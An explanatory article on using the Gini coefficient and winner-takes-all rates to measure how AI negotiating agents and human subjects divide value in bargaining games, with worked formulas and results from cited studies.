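# Gini coefficient and winner-takes-all outcomes as measures of inequality in bargaining between AI agents

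## Bargaining between AI agents and why the division is measured

Researchers use the Gini coefficient and the rate of winner-takes-all outcomes to measure inequality in bargaining between AI agents. An AI agent here is a program that runs on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) and pursues a goal on someone's behalf over many steps, without stopping for instructions at each one. Both measures describe how the agents divide the value of a deal. An evaluator can also check whether the agents reached a deal and how much it was worth.

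Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a one-week classified market in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and at what prices, and the answers became the standing instructions for that employee's agent. The agents posted listings in a chat channel, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals. No human approved any of these steps. In the run that counted, after which employees brought in the actual goods, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

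Those agents haggled in free text, which makes the results hard to score because a price mentioned in conversation could be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving their agents the commands `make_offer` and `respond_to_offer` for anything binding and a separate command, `send_message`, for talk. A computer can then determine who agreed to what without interpreting the chat.

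### One bargain and its vocabulary

Suppose agents A and B have 100 points to divide. If they fail to agree, A gets 30 points and B gets nothing. These are their no-deal payoffs; other terms in the literature are "disagreement point", "outside option" and "BATNA" (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). A payoff is the points, money or utility an agent ends the game with, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An allocation lists what each agent gets under an agreement, so (65, 35) means 65 points for A and 35 for B.

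The surplus is the amount by which an agreement raises the agents' combined payoff above what they would get without a deal. At (65, 35), A gains 65 − 30 = 35 and B gains 35 − 0 = 35, so the surplus is 70. Any allocation of all 100 points has the same surplus, because the agents would have 30 points between them without a deal. An agent's surplus share is its gain divided by the surplus, which here is one half for each agent.

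A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. If A gets 30 points and B gets 0 without a deal, then (65, 35) is a Pareto improvement, but (20, 80) is not, because A loses 10 points. The condition is weak because it allows either agent to take the whole surplus, as B does at (30, 70) and A does at (100, 0).

Researchers often run such games in self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself. Both players are then equally skilled, so if A still comes out ahead on average, the advantage must come from its position, such as the 30 points it can fall back on or the right to make the opening offer.

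In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs, but in a market like Anthropic's they depend on people's preferences, which the agent can only estimate. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books, measured how accurate those estimates were. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's ranking on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The company calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but an allocation that looks fine by the agents' estimates can still look rather worse to the people who receive the books.

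### How a negotiation goes badly

A and B may fail to agree. If each holds out for 80 points, they end with 30 and 0, and the surplus of 70 is lost. Evaluators track this with the agreement rate, also called the deal rate. Not reaching a deal is a failure only when there was a surplus to divide. When a buyer will pay at most $40 and the seller needs at least $50, the right outcome is no deal. Bergemann and colleagues report that frontier models sometimes fail to walk away in such cases and accept prices that leave them worse off than having no deal.

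Agents can also waste value even when they reach a deal. Suppose the 100 points shrink by 10 with every round of talk, and A and B take three rounds to settle on (50, 20). Both do better than they would with no deal, and the outcome counts as a success in the deal rate, but they have lost 30 points that a quick settlement would have kept. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, therefore measures the agreement rate separately from the share of the best possible surplus that the agents realize, and calculates that share both with and without a penalty for delay.

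Then there is the lopsided deal. Compare two agreements:

| Allocation (A, B) | Total | Surplus | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (65, 35) | 100 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| (99, 1) | 100 | 70 | 69 | 1 |

Both deals allocate every available point and are Pareto improvements on no deal. An evaluator who saw only the total could not tell which had occurred.

The same thing happens in a sale. If the buyer values the item at *b*, the seller at *s*, and they trade at price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. The sum is *b* − *s*, which doesn't depend on the price. Anthropic ran several versions of its market in parallel, with different models behind the agents. In one version, an agent on its larger model sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another, with the same buyer and seller, an agent on a smaller model sold it for $38. Whatever the bike was worth to the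 two people, their combined gain was the same both times, but the lower price moved $27 of it from the seller to the buyer.

In Anthropic's survey, asking people whether they got a fair deal did not reveal who had done worse. People with the smaller model got worse prices on average, yet the fairness ratings for the two models' deals were almost identical, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 whose midpoint meant a fair deal. The participants were volunteers from a single company trading household odds and ends, so the exact figures are weak evidence. But if the losing side tends not to notice, the case for measuring the division directly is stronger. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a larger-scale reason in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge, closely tied to the human one, and count worse inequality among its risks.

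Deal rates no longer separate the best models from one another. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 language-model agents negotiated prices with a simulated counterpart whose behaviour the researchers had fully specified. For negotiations where a profitable deal existed, the researchers expressed an agent's score as the rate at which it closed deals multiplied by the average share of the surplus it took in those deals. An agent that closes 90% of its deals and takes 40% of the surplus scores 0.36, as does one that closes 60% and takes 60%. The frontier models closed practically every available deal but differed in how much of the surplus they took.

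An agent can take a large share of the surplus and still reach deals often, so a high deal rate is not reliable evidence of moderation. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the model with the largest surplus share also had the highest deal rate. It opened far from the price it would settle for and then conceded in measured steps. The most accommodating model had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate when it played the buyer.

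### The games

Researchers study bargaining between AI agents with several kinds of game. The simplest is splitting a sum, as in the Ultimatum game in *M3-BENCH* (2026), where one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In buyer-and-seller games, such as the one Bergemann and colleagues built, each side has a private limit and the two haggle over a price. In other games, several parties negotiate a package of issues, as in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), where each of six parties scores the package by its own private table and must reach a minimum score. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, use a resource-trading game in which two players cross a board of coloured squares by giving up matching chips and must get the colours they lack from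 each other. In games with a common resource, such as the harvesting game in *M3-BENCH*, what one player takes is no longer available to the others.

How much the total can reveal depends on the kind of game. When agents split a fixed sum and waste none of it, the total shows only whether they agreed, and everything else of interest is in the division. In trading games, the total itself can grow. Wyse and colleagues give the example of two people, one who prefers apples and one who prefers oranges, who both gain by swapping. A smaller share can then be worth more, since 40 points out of 140 is more than 30 out of 60, and a measure of the division alone would miss that.

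In package games, too, a measure of success can leave out how value is divided. One of the success criteria in the six-party game counts a deal as acceptable if at least five parties, including two particular ones, reach their minimum scores. A party that barely passes its minimum counts the same as one that doubles it, and the sixth party may fall short. Some evaluations measure the division separately. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), which compares negotiations in four languages, has different groups of measures for whether the agents agree, how they allocate value and how the talks unfold.

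### Humans, language models and Bayesian agents in one game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a total can hide a great deal. It compares how much three kinds of player gained in the same trading game and how they played.

Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, they can trade blue for green and share a gain of $0.70 per blue chip. The players take turns proposing trades of one colour for another, and each makes three proposals. The other two players accept or decline at the same time, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. Each player is paid the increase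 in the value of their chips, or nothing if the value falls.

The researchers had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three, with two, three or four colours of chip. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro and groups of Bayesian agents. Each Bayesian agent is a conventional program written for this one game. It keeps a probability for every set of values the other players might have and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. After each acceptance or refusal, it rules out the values that do not fit that response.

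For comparison, Qian and colleagues computed the highest total that any reallocation of the chips could reach without leaving a player worse off than at the start. Real bargainers will not usually reach it, because the calculation uses everyone's private values. The results with three colours were as follows.

| Players | Share of best possible surplus | Proposer's mean gain, accepted trades | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
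|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

The three-point gap between the totals for GPT-4o and the humans is well within chance, but they bargained quite differently. The humans proposed trades close to one chip for one chip, kept a moderate gain for themselves and had a fair number of proposals refused. GPT-4o offered nearly two chips for each one it requested and kept about a third of what a human proposer kept, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but still finished with the largest total.

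Qian and colleagues read the humans' one-for-one trades as a sign of fairness norms. The survey answers partly support this, since many participants wrote afterwards that they had tried to be fair. But two players who trade equal numbers of chips can still gain different amounts. In one game, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10 gained $1.80 by trading nine red chips for nine blue ones. The partner's gain from the same trade depends on how much the partner valued each color.

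GPT-4o's generosity probably did little harm here because the other players were equally generous copies of the same model. A copy that gave too much on its own turn got too much back on another's. If it bargained with a Bayesian agent instead, there is no obvious reason the favours would be returned. That is a guess, since Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, but they too warn that such a habit could lead models to over-compromise in competitive settings. Both language models date from May 2024, so their habits may well have changed since, but the difficulty with totals remains.

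Qian and colleagues also leave out how each group of three shared its gains. They report only the group's total, so $12 could mean $4 for each player or $12 for one and nothing for the other two. Evaluators use two measures to distinguish such outcomes. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the payoffs are by comparing the average difference between agents' payoffs with the average payoff. It is 0 when all the payoffs are equal. The winner-takes-all rate is the share of agreements in which one party gets everything there was to divide.

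## How the Gini coefficient is computed for a few agents

The Gini coefficient, usually written G, is the average absolute difference between the agents' payoffs divided by twice the mean payoff. For *n* agents with payoffs x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the formula is:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2 × n² × mean payoff)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference without its sign. "Ordered pairs" means that comparing A with B and comparing B with A count separately. The sum also includes each agent compared with itself, which makes n² comparisons in all.

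Suppose two agents end a game with 75 and 25 points. The four comparisons give 0, 50, 50 and 0, which add up to 100. The mean payoff is 50 and n² is 4, so the denominator is 2 × 4 × 50 = 400, and G is 100/400 = 0.25.

Researchers often write the denominator as 2n times the total payoff, which is the same number because the total is n times the mean. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses this version for groups of language-model agents that harvest a shared resource. Both this paper and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) subtract G from one to get an equality score.

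G can also be computed from a graph that the economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905. The graph ranks the agents from lowest payoff to highest and plots the share of the total that goes to the bottom 10%, the bottom 20% and so on. If all payoffs are equal, the graph is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise the curve lies below the diagonal, and G is twice the area between the two. With payoffs of 25 and 75, the bottom half of the agents has a quarter of the total, so the curve is at 0.25 at the halfway point. The area between the curve and the diagonal is 0.125, so G is 0.25.

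The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced the index in a 1912 book. In *The origins of the Gini index*, Ceriani and Verme (2012) found 13 formulations in that book, and economists have since added more. In *A formula for the Gini Coefficient*, Dorfman (1979) expressed G in terms of the share of people below each income level, a form that Stochastics Lab uses to model how whole income distributions evolve. The pairwise formula is easier to use for a few agents, and Piatti and colleagues credit it to Gini's book.

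### Two agents

Call the payoffs r₁ and r₂, with r₂ the larger. The comparisons of each agent with itself are zero, so the sum over ordered pairs is 2(r₂ − r₁). The denominator is 2 × 4 × (r₁ + r₂)/2, or 4(r₁ + r₂). Dividing one by the other gives:

G = (r₂ − r₁) / (2(r₁ + r₂))

| Payoffs | Difference | Total | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 75 and 25 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

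With two agents, G is the larger agent's share of the total minus one half. The (99, 1) deal from the earlier example scores 0.49 and the (65, 35) deal scores 0.15. In a two-agent game, G therefore adds no information beyond the shares. It is more useful with three or more agents, where it summarises several shares in one number.

### The top of the scale

When one of two agents takes everything, G is 0.5. Wyse and colleagues use the two-agent form in their resource-trading game and state that 0.5 represents complete inequality. If one of n agents has the whole total T and the others have nothing, the winner differs by T from each of the n − 1 others. Each of those pairs counts twice, so the sum of differences is 2(n − 1)T. The denominator is 2nT, so the maximum G is (n − 1)/n.

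| Number of agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G when one agent has everything | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

When one of n agents receives all the utility, the Gini coefficient reaches its maximum of (n − 1)/n. Descriptions of the coefficient commonly give its range as 0 to 1, and *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), for example, gives 1 as the value when one party receives everything. This is close enough for a country of ten million people, where the maximum is 0.9999999, but it is wrong for a bargaining game between a few agents. With two agents the maximum is 0.5, which a reader who expects a maximum of 1 will take to mean moderate inequality.

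The error also appears in work on small games. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) uses the players' rankings of the outcomes as payoffs, and describes an outcome that one player ranks highly and the others poorly as having a Gini coefficient close to 1. In a two-player game of this kind, the ranks run from 1 to 4, so the most unequal outcome gives payoffs of 4 and 1, for which the formula above gives G = 3/10.

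Other papers correctly state that G can't exceed (n − 1)/n for n agents. *Trust-ya* (Huang, Jung and colleagues, 2021), which presents a betting game for small groups, gives the limit as 1 − 1/N. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives it as two thirds for a three-person game. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes its equality score, one minus G, as lying between 0 and 1, but the score can't fall below 1/n, which is 0.2 for five agents.

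### Rescaling for the number of agents

The maximum Gini coefficient is below 1 because the formula also compares each agent with itself. These n comparisons, out of n² in total, are always zero. They make up half of all comparisons with two agents, but only 1% with a hundred. If researchers leave them out and divide by n(n − 1) instead of n², G is exactly 1 under total inequality for any number of agents. This is the same as multiplying the original G by n/(n − 1).

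Both versions are in use under the same name. *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (2025) adopts n(n − 1) and notes that the n² version is the one that matches the area under Lorenz's curve. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) calls the rescaled version the "normalised Gini coefficient". Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, build the rescaling into their formula for networks of simple simulated agents. Here is what three of these studies would report if one agent ended with everything:

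| Study | Agents | Measure | Value if one agent has everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyse and colleagues | 2 | G | 0.5 |
| Piatti and colleagues | 5 | 1 − G, as a percentage | 20 |
| Abián and colleagues | 30, 100 or 200 | rescaled G | 1 |

Raw values from games with different numbers of agents are not comparable, even when the researchers all use the n² version. Between two agents, a G of 0.5 means that one has everything. Among six agents, G is also 0.5 if three share the total equally and the other three get nothing. Rescaling gives 1 for the pair and 0.6 for the six.

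The problem affects ordinary results as well as extreme ones. Suppose chance alone divides 100 points, with every possible division equally likely. The average G is then 0.25 for two agents, 0.33 for three and 0.42 for six. An evaluator who compared these raw averages might conclude that larger groups bargain less equally, even though the divisions were random. After rescaling, the average is 0.5 in every case. *On income inequality and population size* (2022) cites the economist George Deltas for the general point that if the same random process generates incomes in a small population and a large one, the small one will tend to have the lower G.

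Statisticians usually have a different reason for the correction. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) traces the factor n/(n − 1) to earlier work, including Deltas's, on estimating a whole population's inequality from a small sample. The agents in a bargaining game are the whole population, so there is nothing to estimate. The only reason to rescale is to give every game the same maximum G. *Headphones on the wire* (2017), which applies G to a small number of categories, recommends rescaling for this reason.

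Rescaling also has a drawback, which is that copying every agent changes the score. The n² version gives 0.5 for both (0, 100) and (0, 0, 100, 100), while the rescaled version drops from 1 to 0.67. This matters when comparing countries, because merging two identical countries shouldn't alter their inequality. It probably matters little for bargaining, since a game with four agents is different from a game with two. The rescaled value is safer for comparing games of different sizes, as long as the paper states which version it reports.

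### Three agents

Suppose three agents divide a total of 1, and call their shares a, b and c from smallest to largest. The three differences are b − a, c − a and c − b. When they are added up, b cancels, leaving 2(c − a). Each pair counts twice, so the sum over ordered pairs is 4(c − a). The mean is 1/3 and n² is 9, so the denominator is 2 × 9 × 1/3 = 6. This gives:

G = (2/3) × (largest share − smallest share)

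Agranov and colleagues use this form. Multiplying it by 3/2 gives the rescaled version, which is even simpler because it is the largest share minus the smallest.

| Division | Largest − smallest | G | Rescaled G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

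With three agents, very different divisions can have a G of 1/3. In (0, 1/2, 1/2), two agents get equal shares and the third gets nothing. In (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), everyone gets something, but one agent gets twice as much as the other two combined. All the divisions between these two, such as (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), also have a G of 1/3, because the gap between the largest and smallest shares is still one half. The smallest share can therefore be anything from zero to one sixth.

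Agranov and colleagues found these repeated values in an experiment with university students. Groups of three divided a prize by majority vote, so two players could agree and leave the third with nothing. Among first proposals that passed at the University of California, Irvine, 5% had a G of 1/3 in one-round games. In three-round games, just over 40% had a G of 1/3 and another 39% had a G of 0. Agranov and colleagues interpreted 1/3 as an equal split between two players with the third left out. They could check this against the individual shares, but the coefficient alone could not have shown whether a single dominant player had produced it. An average G would have been even less informative, because it would have fallen between the two common values.

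### What the formula leaves out

Economists chose the coefficient partly for its mathematical properties, and each of these has a cost in bargaining.

Anonymity means that G depends only on the list of payoffs, not on who received which. The divisions (75, 25) and (25, 75) both score 0.25. This is reasonable for a country, whose inequality shouldn't change because two citizens swap incomes. But in bargaining, the evaluator often most wants to know who won. Suppose a buyer and a seller play 100 games, and one side always gets 75 points and the other 25. The average G is 0.25 whether the seller wins every time or the two take turns winning, but only the first pattern suggests that sellers have an advantage. To detect it, the evaluator has to report the surplus share of each named agent or role.

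G also stays the same when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. An evaluator can therefore compare a game in dollars with a game in points, but G gives no sign of waste. If two agents could have had 50 points each and end with 5 each, G is 0 in both cases. (Adding the same amount to every payoff does change G, so the choice of zero point matters.)

Piatti and colleagues found that groups can have similar equality scores even when their total harvests differ greatly. In their experiments, groups of five agents drew on a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, that could recover each month if they left enough of it. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku exhausted the resource in the first month every time and harvested about 17% of what was possible, with an equality score of 91 out of 100. Agents running on GPT-4o lasted nine months on average and harvested 55%, with an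 equality score of 94.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is another example. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper expresses the payoffs as penalties, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection. G is 0 in both cases because the two players receive equal penalties, even though the penalties for mutual defection are three times as large.

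They then multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this doesn't change the game, but the cooperation rates of the five commercial language models they tested changed substantially, often in opposite directions. Scaling every payoff equally leaves the Gini formula's result unchanged, but it may change how the agents play, so a G measured in a game for 10 points may not hold for the same game played for 10,000.

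G counts as a measure of inequality because it satisfies the transfer principle, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle. This requires G to fall whenever a richer agent gives something to a poorer one without the two changing places in the ranking. Moving a fraction *d* of the total from one agent to another who is *k* places lower reduces G by 2*kd*/*n*, provided the order of the agents doesn't change. Among six agents, moving 6% of the total from the top to the bottom lowers G by 0.1, while moving it down a single place lowers G by 0.02.

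The effect of a transfer of a given size on the Gini coefficient depends on how many places apart the two agents rank, not on how poor the recipient is. For example, the division (0, 0.4, 0.6) has a Gini coefficient of 0.40. If the top agent gives 0.05 to the middle one, the division becomes (0, 0.45, 0.55). If the middle agent instead gives 0.05 to the bottom one, it becomes (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). Both transfers lower the coefficient to 0.37, but the agent with nothing benefits only from the second. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* raises the general objection that equality measures give no particular priority to those who are worst off.

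The transfer principle also applies only when the total is fixed. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore adds an efficiency requirement, under which any Pareto improvement must count as better. G does not meet this requirement. If a deal takes two agents from 10 points each to 10 and 40, neither loses, but G rises from 0 to 0.3. Training agents only to lower G would teach them to refuse that deal or discard the extra 30 points.

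### Negative payoffs and a mean of zero

Everything so far assumes that no payoff is negative. This assumption often fails in bargaining when payoffs are measured as gains over having no deal, because agents sometimes accept prices that leave them worse off, as Bergemann and colleagues found. A loss increases the differences between agents and lowers the mean, so G can exceed its usual maximum.

| Payoffs | Difference | Total | G |
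|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −5 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 and −9 | 19 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 10 and −10 | 20 | 0 | undefined |
| 5 and −10 | 15 | −5 | −1.5 |

The two-agent maximum of 0.5 no longer applies when payoffs can be negative. A one-point change in the total payoff can make the Gini coefficient (G) several times larger, and G is negative when losses exceed gains.

Abián and colleagues simulate agents that play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with their neighbours in a network and can lose points. When an agent defects against a cooperator, it gains 3 and the cooperator loses 2. For that encounter, the ordinary formula gives 5/(2 × 1) = 2.5, which is above the coefficient's usual maximum of 1. Abián and colleagues therefore replace the total in the denominator with the sum of the payoffs' absolute values, which is 5 here, and rescale for the number of agents. Their version gives 1 for this encounter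 and never exceeds 1.

The modified coefficient works less well for a pair of agents than for the networks of 30 or more that Abián and colleagues simulated. With two agents, it equals 1 whenever one gains and the other loses, because the difference between their payoffs is then the sum of the two absolute values. Payoffs of (10, −1) and (10, −10) both score 1, and so does (10, 0), where neither agent loses anything. The coefficient also stays the same if every payoff changes sign, so (−1, −3) scores the same as (1, 3). Abián and colleagues report the share of agents with a negative payoff as a separate measure, which distinguishes some of these cases.

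If every agent ends with zero, the formula gives 0/0 and G is undefined. Abián and colleagues set it to 0 in this case. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the mean, which avoids the division by zero and also gives 0. Both methods count a game that produced nothing for anyone as perfectly equal. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* instead excludes games whose total is too close to zero from its per-game averages.

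## Winner-takes-all outcomes: how they are defined and when theory predicts them

An evaluator can compute a Gini coefficient from the payoffs alone, but a winner-takes-all rate also requires a cutoff for how little the losing side must get. Researchers have used different cutoffs.

In their resource-trading game, Wyse and colleagues let two players sign a contract before play begins. In one kind of contract, each player can promise the other up to 20 points, which it gives if it reaches its own goal. The researchers classify such a contract as winner-takes-all when only one player gets any points from the other for finishing. This happened on 39% of the boards where one player held the stronger position. The classification depends only on whether a promise is zero, so a contract that gives A one point and B nothing counts as winner-takes-all, while one that gives A 20 points and B one point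 does not.

Agranov and colleagues, who had students divide a prize in groups of three, use a looser rule. They call a proposal "dictatorial" if every player other than the proposer would get less than 5% of the prize. Some tolerance makes sense because a selfish proposer may add a token amount to secure a vote, and a rule requiring exactly zero would miss a 99–1 split.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the number of outcomes counted as winner-takes-all. Suppose the smaller share in ten two-party deals is 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 20, 40 and 50% of the total. Two deals count if the smaller share must be zero, but six count if it can be as high as 5%.

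| Rule for the smaller share | Deals that count | Winner-takes-all rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 2 | 20% |
| Less than 5% | 5 | 50% |
| 5% or less | 6 | 60% |
| Less than 10% | 7 | 70% |

Even the difference between "less than 5%" and "5% or less" can matter. In one version of the student experiment, theory predicts that the proposer keeps 95%, gives one player 5% and gives the other nothing. That proposal is not dictatorial under the researchers' rule, since 5% is not less than 5%. (They report that reasonable alternatives to the threshold don't alter their results.)

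A limit on each loser's share also becomes weaker as the number of agents grows. If two losers get 4.9% each, the winner has about 90%. If nine losers get 4.9% each, the winner has only about 56%, which few people would call winner-takes-all. For larger groups, a threshold on the winner's share is probably better.

### Why evaluators need a count as well as an average

Here are four sets of two-agent deals, with the 5% rule applied to each:

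| Deals | Mean G | Winner-takes-all rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 100–0, half at 50–50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| All at 75–25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| All at 90–10 | 0.40 | 0% |
| All at 50–50 | 0 | 0% |

The first two sets have the same mean Gini coefficient, but in the first, half the losing agents' owners get nothing. The evaluator should look for what separates those games from the even ones, which might be the opening move or one model's tendency to give in. In the second set, one side has a steady advantage in every game. The count of winner-takes-all outcomes is zero for both of the last two sets, so it can't replace the mean Gini coefficient.

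### The ultimatum game

Self-interested play can lead to a winner-takes-all outcome even when nobody makes a mistake. The simplest case is the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to divide 100 points and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision. A responder that is offered one point gets nothing if it refuses, so it accepts. A proposer that foresees this offers one point and keeps 99. If the responder would also accept zero, which leaves it no worse off than refusing, the proposer can keep all 100.

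The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own choice at any stage of the game, including stages that play never reaches. This last condition rules out empty threats. A responder might threaten to refuse any offer below 50, but when it is offered 10, it gets 10 points by accepting and none by refusing.

This argument assumes that both players care only about their own points, that each knows this about the other, and that they will not meet again. It also assumes that the responder gets zero points without a deal. A responder who would get 30 points without a deal will refuse 29, so the proposer can take only what remains after giving the responder 30.

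People do not play this way. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) summarises decades of experiments in which human proposers gave away slightly more than 40% of the pie on average, and most often exactly half.

### Three players and a majority vote

With three players and a majority vote, a proposer needs only one other player's vote, so it can look for whoever will accept the smallest share. Agranov and colleagues describe a legislature of three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who have a dollar to divide. Alice makes the first proposal. If it gets fewer than two votes, Bob makes one, and if that fails too, Carol makes the last. If all three fail, each person gets a no-deal payoff, say 20 cents for Alice, 30 for Bob and 40 for Carol.

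Backward induction starts with Carol's proposal in round 3. She needs one vote besides her own. Alice will accept 20 cents, because that is what she gets if the proposal fails, and Bob will accept 30. Carol therefore gives Alice 20 cents, gives Bob nothing and keeps 80. She and Alice form a minimal winning coalition, the smallest group whose votes can pass a division.

In round 2, Bob knows that if his proposal fails, Alice will get 20 cents and Carol 80. Alice's vote is therefore much cheaper, so he gives her 20 cents, keeps 80 and leaves Carol with nothing.

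In round 1, Alice can see that Carol will get nothing if the game continues, so Carol has no reason to refuse any offer. Alice proposes to keep the whole dollar, and Carol votes yes. If Carol needs to gain something to vote yes, one cent is enough.

| Round | Proposer | Cheapest vote | Division in cents (Alice, Bob, Carol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Carol | Alice, for 20 | (20, 0, 80) |
| 2 | Bob | Alice, for 20 | (20, 80, 0) |
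| 1 | Alice | Carol, for 0 | (100, 0, 0) |

Alice takes the dollar even though Carol appears to be in the best position, with the highest no-deal payoff and the final proposal. Carol's strength in round 3 makes her vote too expensive for Bob in round 2. Because Bob will leave her out, Alice can have her vote for nothing in round 1. If Bob's no-deal payoff is lower than Alice's, the divisions in the later rounds change, but Alice still takes the dollar. The one exception Agranov and colleagues give is when Alice and Bob would each get 50 cents without a deal and Carol would get nothing.

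The prediction also depends on what the players know about the order of proposers. Suppose all no-deal payoffs are zero and a lottery picks each round's proposer only when the round begins. If Alice's first proposal fails, each player can expect a third of the dollar on average, so Alice must offer one partner a third and keeps two thirds. If the players instead learn the next proposer's name one round ahead, Alice can again find a partner who expects nothing, and she takes everything. This small rule change raises the predicted Gini coefficient from 4/9 to 2/3, the maximum for three players.

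### What students did in the voting game

Agranov and colleagues tested these predictions with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine, in games of one, two or three rounds. Every session had 15 or 20 games, with new groups each time. The researchers analysed only the second half of each session, when the players had some experience.

The researchers set the no-deal payoffs so that the three versions would be almost the same game in theory. In the three-round version, everyone got nothing if all the proposals failed. In the shorter versions, two players got 5% each and the third got 90%, which is close to what theory predicts for the rounds left out. The first proposer should therefore take nearly everything in every version where the players know who proposes next. The versions differ mainly in how far ahead the players have to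 think.

This is the average share the first proposer kept when the first proposal passed:

| Rounds | Theory | Caltech | Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 61% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 43% |

The students almost never proposed the winner-takes-all division that theory predicts for the two- and three-round games. Such dictatorial proposals made up less than 3% of the total in every version, and the students moved further from the prediction as the game grew longer. Knowing the order of proposers made no clear difference. In Irvine's three-round games, the first proposer kept between 41% and 44% whether or not the players knew who would propose next.

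Gini coefficients (G) that indicate an equal split were more common in three-round games than in one-round games, rising from 22% to 52% of divisions at Caltech and from 13% to 81% at Irvine. At Caltech, a G of 1/3, which the researchers read as an even split between two players, accounted for 11% to 13% of divisions in the shorter games and 37% in three-round games. A G of 0, the other value that indicates an equal split, rose from 9% in one-round games to 15% in three-round games. The change came sooner at Irvine, where a G of 1/3 already accounted for just over 40% of divisions in two-round games.

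Many of these equal splits still left one player out. In Caltech's three-round games, when the first proposer knew that another player would propose next, 77% of first proposals gave one player less than 5% of the prize. But proposers offered more to the partner whose vote they wanted than they did in one-round games. When they chose the partner whom theory identifies as weak, they tried to keep 77% of the prize in one-round games but only 53% in three-round games.

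Agranov and colleagues argue that the proposers were mostly protecting themselves. In one-round games, the inequality of a proposal had no detectable effect on how players voted once the researchers accounted for each player's own share. In three-round games, unequal proposals lost votes. Given how people voted at Caltech, a purely selfish proposer would have done best by keeping 76% in a one-round game and 53% in a three-round game. Proposers tried to keep close to these amounts when they picked a weak partner.

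A short calculation shows why uncertainty has this effect. Suppose a proposer has no idea what a partner will insist on, so an offer of a share *x* is accepted with probability *x*, and the proposer expects nothing if the offer is rejected. The expected payoff is *x*(1 − *x*). An offer of 10% is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the prize on average, and an offer of half is worth 0.25, the maximum. A selfish proposer who can't tell how strong the partner is should therefore offer half.

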